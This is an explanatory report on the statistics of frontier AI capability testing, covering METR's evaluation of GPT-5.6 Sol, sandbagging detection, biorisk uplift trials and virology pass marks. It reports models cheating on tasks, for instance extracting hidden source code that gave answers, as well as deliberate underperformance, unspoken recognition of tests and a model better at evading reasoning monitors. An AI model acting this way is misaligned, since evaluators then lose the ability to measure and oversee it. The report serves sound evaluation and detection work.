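METR's confidence intervals don't account for a model passing a task without doing the work, or failing a task it could have done. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, and it cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same agent software. METR calculated three 50% time horizons from the same runs, ranging from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, and considered none of them a robust measurement.

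METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The US standards agency NIST argues that, for measurement, it doesn't matter whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. Either way, the test may no longer measure what the evaluator thinks it does.

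### Three horizons from the same runs

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Suppose a model attempts a long task six times. It passes once and fails once without cheating, and it cheats in the other four runs. Its success rate is 17% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 83% if the evaluator counts it as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops those four runs.

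Counting cheating as failure measures capability correctly only if the model could not have solved the task honestly. If the model could have solved it but took a shortcut because it was quicker, the rule understates what the model can do. Under this rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

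Counting cheating as success treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. That might be defensible for a threshold about hacking, since breaking into a scoring system takes some of the same skills. But for a threshold about automating research, a copied answer doesn't show that the model could have produced it on its own. The rule is also unfair to models that follow the instructions, as NIST notes. The 270-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since it is about nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

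Dropping the runs in which Sol cheated gives an accurate estimate of its ability only if it was as likely to cheat on a task it could solve as on one of the same length that it couldn't. The remaining runs overstate its ability if it cheated mostly when it was stuck, and understate it if it cheated mostly on tasks it could have solved.

Dropping the runs with cheating also removed the data METR most needed. A task disappears from the analysis if the model cheats on every attempt, and this happened to several informative long tasks. The suite already had few long tasks, and the short ones give little information about a model this strong. On a log scale, the interval became more than three times as wide, which corresponds to losing about nine tenths of the information. Part of that loss occurred because the estimate rose to 71 hours, well beyond the length of the longest task.

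With a cut score of 50 hours, the result would depend on how cheating is scored. Counting it as failure would rule the capability out, counting it as success would put the model far above the cut score, and dropping the runs with cheating would leave the question open. Repeating the same tasks would not settle the question, since the model could cheat again. An evaluator would learn more by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, because this would test what the model does without those loopholes instead of assuming it.

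Clearer instructions may also help. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. The cheating rate also varies between tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples on cybersecurity tasks, compared with 15% for the earlier GPT-5.5.

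Even a low rate of cheating can distort a score. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, and used an AI monitor to search 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14, about 4% of the total. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the interval from ten hours to six. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models, so a few cheating runs may still have counted as passes.

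### How METR judged the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and the more severe Critical. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not meet the Critical threshold. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

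This argument works only if the best existing models are far below the threshold. If they had been just below Critical, showing that Sol was not far ahead of them would not have ruled out the capability. The trend is also weak evidence about a model that departs from it. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said it could not rule out a significant break in the trend, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough.

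OpenAI's own tests supported the same conclusion, since no GPT-5.6 model reached even the High threshold. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Sol did better than earlier models but solved only some of the difficult ones. In another test, models had five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small open-source model, and they often relied on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI gave a trial in that test zero if a judging model classified it as cheating, so the test's scores may understate capability in the same way as METR's 11.3-hour figure.

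OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The result was also soon out of date as a guide to OpenAI's best models. By November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

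### Why a low score is only a lower bound

Unlike cheating, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) lowers a model's score. Weak elicitation also lowers it, but without the model intending it. In both cases, the test measures θ − s, where θ is the model's best ability and s is the shortfall.

Once the evaluator has removed cheating, s cannot be negative. A high score can therefore still rule a capability in, subject to the usual statistical error, because the model's best performance is at least as good as the performance on the test. A low score cannot rule the capability out unless the evaluator also has an upper limit on s. With 95% confidence, the condition is

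estimate + 1.645 × standard error + largest plausible s < cut score

AISI gives a similar warning about its own results. It spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, but that AISI stressed the results showed minimum capabilities, not upper limits. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at the same network, but by the same reasoning, it might have succeeded with better tools or prompting.

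METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that the scaffold, the software around a model, can matter a lot. The horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, although METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond five million, which is some evidence that a larger budget would not have changed the result much. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.

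Evidence about deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to get. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly and found that its accuracy did not drop. In another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. Sol also mentioned being evaluated less often than a version of GPT-5.5 did, in 16% of samples compared with 43%. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them without saying so.

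METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, which suggested that it would also notice more serious problems. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Cheating rates have since fallen for some developers. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). By METR's argument, a rate that low is reassuring only if evaluators' monitoring would still catch the cheating. OpenAI found that, in some tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning.

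### Looking for underperformance in the answers

Psychologists check for faked impairment by looking for scores far below chance on multiple-choice tests. Someone who knows nothing scores at about chance, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. With forty questions and four options each, guessing produces ten correct answers on average and four or fewer only 1.6% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models that had been told to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, so the check has little to detect in such models.

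Another check compares a model's results on easy and hard items. A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely a pattern of passes and failures is for a test-taker with the estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one called l_z. Its starting point is the log-likelihood of the results,

l = Σ[u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P)]

where u is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the chance of passing at the estimated ability. Subtracting the value of l expected at that ability, and dividing by its standard deviation, gives l_z. A strongly negative value means that the results are surprising.

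Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of five easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of five hard ones. If it passes all the easy items and fails all the hard ones, l_z is about +1.1. If it passes three easy items and two hard ones, its total score is still five, but l_z is about −3.2.

The researchers tested the statistic on 196 items from HarmBench, which a model passes by refusing a harmful request. A prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction applied to every item (uniform), to the model's weakest category of harm (targeted), or only to items with a trigger phrase (triggered). The researchers also worded the prompt in three ways: as a plain instruction, a persona and an incentive.

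The auditor had no normal results from the same model for comparison and did not know which runs had the extra instruction. The researchers set the cutoff to flag 10% of 171 models behaving normally.

| Where the instruction applied | Runs flagged by person-fit | Median change in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only (targeted) | 90% | 0.24 to 0.35 for both selective versions |
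| Trigger phrase only (triggered) | 97% | as above |
| Every item (uniform) | 35% | 1.69 |

Person-fit can detect selective changes because they make a model's results inconsistent. A model that is cautious only in its weakest category refuses requests there that few models refuse, but still answers requests elsewhere that most models refuse. If a model is uniformly more cautious, its results resemble those of an ordinary model with a different ability level. With the plain and persona wordings, person-fit caught only about a fifth of these uniform runs.

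The researchers caught most of those by comparing the model with its own earlier results. They estimated its ability again from 40 items and flagged a run if the change was large enough for a test of that length to detect. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of runs in every version. But the comparison requires earlier results from when the model was behaving normally. A developer testing a new model before release may have none, and results from a weaker predecessor would not reveal that the new model was hiding an improvement.

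Each percentage in the table comes from only 30 or 31 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 90% figure would extend from about 75% to 97%. If one model in 20 underperformed selectively, a check that caught 90% of those models and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would also raise many false alarms, and only about a third of its flags would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of sandbagging.

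The larger limitation is that a prompt told the models how to behave. The researchers warn that models prompted this way may be easier to catch than models that vary their behaviour strategically. The experiment also changed how willing the models were to help with harmful requests, and their HarmBench scores went up. The experiment did not test whether person-fit can detect a model that hides a capability by getting questions wrong.

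Using person-fit in a threshold test also requires giving up some precision. If a model has an even chance of passing every item, every pattern of results is equally likely and l_z cannot distinguish them. Placing all the items at the cut therefore gives the most precision there but makes the test least able to reveal inconsistent results from a model near the cut. If the test also included ten items two units easier than the cut, each with a discrimination of 1.5, a model at the cut would fail three or more of them only about 1% of the time. Several failures would therefore suggest a broken tool, poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance.

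An evaluator can also try to remove underperformance without first proving that it exists. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team classified one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. But training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in every underperforming model.

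The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it a poor way to identify sandbagging. That isn't a problem in a threshold test, because the evaluator needs to know what the model can do, not why it scored lower before. Taylor and colleagues caution that real sandbagging might be harder to remove, and that their sample of models is too small to provide statistical guarantees.

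### A worked example of an elicitation shortfall

The results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggest a plausible size for the shortfall. Its 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.8, so if the horizon fell from 2 hours 42 minutes to one hour, the log odds of passing a task would fall by about 0.8. On items with a discrimination of 1.5, that is a loss of about half a unit of ability, more than twice the 0.21 standard error of the earlier forty-item test.

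That test had all its items at the cut and ruled the capability out if a model passed 14 or fewer of them. The table gives the chance of wrongly clearing a model exactly at the cut, with full elicitation and with elicitation that falls half a unit short.

| Test | Most passes allowed for a rule-out | Wrongly cleared, full elicitation | Wrongly cleared, shortfall of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 items | 14 | 4% | 72% |
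| 160 items | 69 | 5% | 99.9% |
| 40 items, with an allowance for the shortfall | 7 | 0.002% | 3% |

Quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error but makes the wrong verdict almost certain. The longer test measures the model's performance more precisely, and that performance is half a unit below what the model can do.

Lowering the limit to seven passes protects against a shortfall of this size, but it also makes safe models harder to clear. The evaluator would clear a model that performs a full unit below the cut on the test only 55% of the time. If better elicitation gave the evaluator good reason to believe the shortfall was at most 0.2 units, the evaluator could raise the limit to 11 passes. The risk of wrongly clearing a model at the cut would then be about 4%, and the weaker model would be cleared 95% of the time. The evaluator would need more than 100 items to do as well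 while still allowing for a half-unit shortfall.

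## Claude Opus 4: a small human trial close to a risk limit

Many capability thresholds concern what people could do with a model's help. Researchers test this directly by giving some people the model and others only the internet, then measuring how much better the first group's work is, which they call uplift. Each result takes a person hours or days to produce, so these trials have far fewer results than a benchmark. In May 2025, a trial with groups of 8 to 10 people contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models.

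### The trial and its two limits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which outside participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

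| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made critical errors, including those who used Opus 4. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 under the same version of the rubric.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The range between these limits resembles the zone of indifference in Wald's sequential test. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule the capability out.

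### How precise the ratio was

The trial's description doesn't define "±", and Anthropic left the passage unchanged in a later version of the card. The number after it could be a standard deviation (how much individual scores vary), a standard error (the uncertainty in the group's average), or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval.

Suppose it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people. The standard error of each average is then 13/√9, or 4.3 percentage points. That is 17.3% of the control group's average and 6.9% of the Opus 4 group's. For a ratio, these proportional errors are the ones that matter, and they combine as

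standard error of the log ratio = √(0.173² + 0.069²) = 0.186

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.365, and e^0.365 is 1.44. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by 1.44 gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 3.6. (The formula is approximate for such small groups. Using a t-distribution widens the interval to about 1.7 to 3.8.)

The table repeats the calculation for each meaning of "±". The last column gives the group size that would put the upper limit for Opus 4 below 2.8, if a larger trial found the same averages and spread.

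| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 ratio, 95% interval | Sonnet 4 ratio, 95% interval | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 | about 80 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 | about 190 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 | about 740 |

The third meaning is unlikely. A standard error of 13 points with nine people implies a standard deviation of 39 points. For a control group averaging 25%, almost every score would then have to be near 0 or near 100, which is hard to reconcile with every plan containing critical errors.

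None of the three intervals for Opus 4 is entirely below 2.8 or entirely above 5, so the trial could not rule the capability in or out. For Sonnet 4, the whole interval is below 2.8 only if "±" is a standard deviation. Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, so 1.70 may be too low for the released model.

### How many people a rule-out takes

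The figure of 80 people comes from the same formula. Ruling the capability out requires only an upper limit, so the 95% multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96. With n people per group, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.559/√n, and the condition is

1.645 × 0.559/√n < ln(2.8/2.53) = 0.101

This gives n of about 82. Requiring the upper end of the usual two-sided interval to be below 2.8 would take about 117.

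Even with 82 people per group, a new trial would rule the capability out only if it again gave a ratio of 2.53 or less. If the true ratio is 2.53, about half of such trials would give a higher one and fail to rule the capability out. An 80% chance of ruling it out would take nearly 190 people per group. If a model's true ratio is 1.70, the ratio measured for Sonnet 4, nine people per group give roughly the same chance. Groups of nine are therefore large enough to clear a model well below the limit but far too small for one close to it.

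The control group contributes 86% of the variance in the log ratio, because the same error in points is a larger fraction of its lower average. The most efficient trial would therefore put more people in the control group. About 99 people in the control group and 40 with Opus 4 would give the same precision as 82 in each, with 139 participants instead of 164. A developer could also reuse the control results for its next model if the task, rubric and type of participant stayed the same. But a control group that scored unusually high or low by chance would then distort every comparison. If the true control average were 20%, the ratio would be 3.15 for Opus 4 and 2.1 for Sonnet 4.

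Some sources of error would remain even with more participants. Everyone in the trial worked on the same kind of plan, and one firm graded the results. A model might help more with a different scenario. A larger trial would therefore need several scenarios and independent graders.

### An upper limit the scores could not reach

If scores cannot exceed 100%, a control average of 25% limits the ratio to 4. Even a group that scored 100% would fall short of Anthropic's upper limit of 5, which would require a score of 125%. The lower limit requires only 70%, so the trial could show that a model had passed the acceptable range but not that it had reached the range of significant added risk.

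Anthropic also expressed the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term in that passage. It might mean the difference between the two scores, or that difference divided by the score with the model. With a control average of 25%, neither can exceed 0.75. Under the second definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to a ratio of 5, because 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

A harder task or stricter rubric would lower the control average and leave more room for improvement, but it would also make the ratio less precise. With a control average of 12%, the limits would correspond to scores of about 34% and 60%, both achievable. But if scores still had a standard deviation of 13 points, the interval for a model at the lower limit would extend by a factor of about 2.1 on either side, compared with 1.44 in the actual trial. The designer has to choose a difficulty that keeps both limits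 within the scale, then recruit enough people to measure the low control score precisely.

### Ratios and differences

The same scores can be reported as a difference, which is less sensitive than the ratio to the control average. Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 26 to 50 points if "±" is a standard deviation. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, a change of less than one standard error, the difference would have risen only to 40.5 points, but the ratio would have reached the 2.8 limit.

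The two measures can also rank risks differently. Suppose one model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.1% to 0.5%, and another raises it from 20% to 50%. The first has the larger ratio, 5 against 2.5, but the second has the larger difference. Over 1,000 attempts, the second adds 300 successes on average, while the first adds four. Evaluators can avoid much of the confusion by publishing both groups' results and stating the limit in the measure that their threat analysis uses.

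A rubric score isn't a chance of success, though. If a plan had three independent steps, and each group completed each step at a rate equal to its average score, the control group would complete all three 1.6% of the time and the Opus 4 group 25% of the time, a ratio of about 16 instead of 2.5. Every plan contained critical errors, so the real chance of success could also have been near zero in both groups. Converting a ratio of scores into added risk therefore requires a model of how errors combine.

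### The decision to apply the safeguards

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says the policy requires ASL-3 if a model reaches this threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. A trial too imprecise to show that a model is far enough below the threshold therefore leads to ASL-3 safeguards.

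Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, though it had not found that the model had done so. It ruled this out for Sonnet 4. Besides the trial, the evidence included question-based tests and long sessions in which biosecurity experts probed the models. Some outside experts reported that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

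The safeguards included classifiers (separate models that block a narrow range of harmful content) and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had started preparing them before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them, and it could remove them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. This made a precautionary decision easier than if the company had first needed to develop the safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, which fits the sample sizes above.

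### Criticism and reply

A few weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, criticised this kind of evidence in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They objected that Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor an explanation of where the limits came from. They also noted that five times a control score of 25% would be 125%, and that Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores. Some details could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg saw no such reason to withhold the range.

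Their other objection was that the trial involved only writing. Skeptics of AI-enabled biological weapons say the main obstacles are hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, and a written plan tests neither properly. Ho and Berg concluded that developers' existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make such weapons. They still considered Anthropic's decision largely justified, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger either, and they noted that Anthropic had disclosed more than its competitors. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

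In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) answered skeptics in general. Anthropic conceded that text-based trials are "imperfect proxies", but argued that they show AI could plausibly give a non-expert better help than the internet does. It did not explain the two limits. It also described a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, which found no uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well on the pilot's basic tasks, so there was little room for AI to help. Anthropic took the result as a sign that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many thought, and said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study.

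### A trial with 153 people in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results of that larger study in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks either with AI models, including Claude Opus 4, or with only the internet. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, and the main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

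The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If "±" meant a standard deviation in the planning trial, this interval is wider than the one for Opus 4 there, even though this trial had about eight times as many people per group. The laboratory result was pass or fail, and hardly anyone passed. At a success rate of 6.6%, P(1 − P) is about a quarter of its maximum, so each person provided little information, as with a test item that is far too hard.

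The planners had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is easier to interpret as a difference. AI changed the completion rate by −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +6. This rules out anything like the 22-point gain that the trial's planners expected. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

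The upper limit on the ratio is 2.62, just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. If one more person with AI had completed the core tasks, the upper limit would have risen to about 3.1. If AI truly made no difference, a trial with this success rate would need about 165 people per group to have an 80% chance of putting a one-sided upper limit below 2.8.

Partial progress provided more evidence. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. On the core task that most people could complete, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. A future trial could use progress through the steps as its main measure and run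 a larger pilot to check that the tasks are not too hard.

### Larger effects on computer-based work

AI helped novices far more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. (The ratio of those rounded figures is 3.4, so the published estimate probably includes a statistical adjustment.)

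| Trial | People | Without AI | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | 25% | 63% | 2.53 (1.8–3.6)* | 38 points |
| Computer-based problems | 57 in all | 5% | 17% | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | 12 points |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 76 and 77 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | −1.4 points |

(*If "±" is a standard deviation and each group had nine people.)

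The computer-based trial has the largest ratio and the planning trial has the largest difference. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the laboratory and computer-based trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The intervals support this, though the trials also differed in their tasks and participants.

Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants worked on some problems with AI and on others without it. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes much of the variation between individuals, which helps when the group is small. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't eliciting the models' full capability. An uplift trial therefore measures what its participants can get from a model, and more practised users might get more.

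The UK's AI Security Institute found a similarly large effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible laboratory protocols as those using only the internet. It also reports that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in the institute's internal studies.

### A decision rule based on differences

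*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these trials, which had 527 participants. The researchers, from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, set their decision rule before collecting data. Non-experts wrote plans in one of four weapons domains, with or without help from an unreleased model. Experts who did not know which plans had AI help graded each plan four to six times.

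Under the rule, uplift was material if a difference was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. The difference had to appear both when people started a plan with the model and when they used the model to revise a plan they had written without it. Only the radiological domain met these criteria. In response, the developer changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test.

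In biology, 139 people took part and the trial found no material uplift, which is weaker than ruling it out. If scores had a standard deviation of 13% of the scale, as in one reading of the Opus 4 trial, the 95% margin would be about 4.5 points with 49 people using the model from the start and 90 working without it. An observed gain of 8 points would not count as material uplift under the rule, yet the true gain could be as high as 12.5 points. To rule out material uplift, the upper limit of the interval would have to be below 10 points.

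The revision comparison also mixes the model's help with the benefit of extra time. People revised their plans with the model on a second day, and some improvement would be likely even if the model were useless. No group revised its plans without the model, and adding one would separate the two effects.

### What changed in Anthropic's decisions

The larger trials did not settle whether newer Claude models were above the ASL-3 threshold. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether the model passed the successor to that threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, but it applied strong safeguards anyway. By September, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic was treating several of its models as having the capability.

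Once a company applies the safeguards whatever a trial of novices shows, making the trial more precise no longer affects that decision. Anthropic's human trials have moved towards a higher threshold, for help with new weapons, and those for Mythos Preview used people with doctoral training in biology. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 asked Anthropic to expand its human trials. Far fewer people are suitable participants at this level, so it will be harder to recruit groups large enough to rule out a capability near the threshold.

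## Pass marks taken from human experts: the Virology Capabilities Test

Anthropic took the limits for its human trial of Claude Opus 4 from a threat analysis, but it based the pass mark for another test in the same evaluation, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on human experts' scores. The VCT measures how well a test-taker can troubleshoot virology experiments, and expert virologists average 22.1% on it. Anthropic judged that a model reached the threshold if it scored at least that much with good elicitation. Opus 4 did, but so did Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had released without the stricter safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the test had saturated, so it could no longer help rule out the capability.

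The problem was where Anthropic had set the pass mark, not imprecision. For a model that scores 22.1% on 322 questions, the standard error from the random choice of questions is only about 2.3 percentage points.

### How SecureBio built the test

In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, describes how it made the test. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six years. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of material that SecureBio considered too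 hazardous.

In the version that Anthropic used, each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and none of the others, with no partial credit. With seven statements, a random selection is right less than 1% of the time. The rule also makes scores look low compared with accuracy on individual statements. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80.6% of the time, independently, gets only 22% of the questions right. If that accuracy rises to 91.1%, the score rises to 52%.

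SecureBio calculated the human average by giving each virologist only questions from their declared specialties. Models answer every question, so the comparison favours the humans. The answer key for each question is what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts matched it less often than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the key, and some of those answers may be correct.

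### Why the experts' average became the line

Anthropic used the VCT to rule the capability out. Its bar for ruling a capability in is higher and requires consistent success and usually a human trial. A model that can't match an ordinary virologist at troubleshooting is unlikely to replace the expert adviser a novice lacks, and the experts' average of 22.1% was an available measure of how an ordinary virologist performs. Anthropic gives no other argument for that pass mark, and there is no reason to think that danger rises sharply there.

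A score above the line is much harder to interpret. Ho and Berg argue that poor results on biology benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that good results are highly ambiguous. They consider the VCT more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench, a set of general biology research questions, because the VCT targets practical knowledge that people rarely write down. But SecureBio says the test doesn't measure hazard as such, since all the techniques it covers are used daily in beneficial research. It also doesn't test manual skill or access to materials. Critics might add that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials and the AI models themselves can take a novice far enough to get stuck.

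An average is also an odd pass mark, because about half of the experts would fail it. The table shows how much the choice of human standard matters.

| Human standard on the VCT | Approximate score | A model that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical virologist | 22% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 |
| Better than 75% of virologists | 34% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
| Better than 94% of virologists | 44% | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 |
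| Better than every virologist tested | 52% | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |

The scores are approximate because SecureBio ranked each model against an expert on that expert's own questions. If the pass mark had been the best expert's score instead of the typical expert's, a model would have reached it about two years later.

According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3%, making it the second model to outscore every expert, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ± 0.3% probably describes variation between runs on the same questions. The standard error from random selection of questions would be about 2.8 points.

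Models that anyone can download now score about as well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in SecureBio's July 2026 revision, where experts score 21.1%. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own Beam scored 52%. On a related test about human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%, compared with an expert reference of 31%. A pass mark set at the experts' level therefore no longer distinguishes between these models.

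### How licensing exams set a pass mark

A licensing board wants to know what a borderline candidate, someone barely competent enough to practise, would score. In the Angoff method, proposed in 1971, each judge estimates the chance that such a candidate would pass each item. *Insights into the Angoff method* explains that each judge's estimates are added up, and the average of the judges' totals is the cut score. On a three-item test, a judge who estimates chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 has a total of two out of three. In IRT terms, the judges are estimating the expected score at the threshold, which an analyst can convert into an ability.

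The bookmark method uses IRT directly. Judges get a booklet of the items in order of difficulty and mark the last one that a borderline candidate should be able to answer. The analyst converts that item into an ability level, which depends on how likely a correct answer must be to count as "able to answer". Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, used a 67% chance. On an item with a discrimination of 1.5, that puts the ability 0.47 units above the item's difficulty. If the judges were thinking of a 50% chance, the cut score would be almost half a unit too high, more than twice the standard error of the earlier forty-item test.

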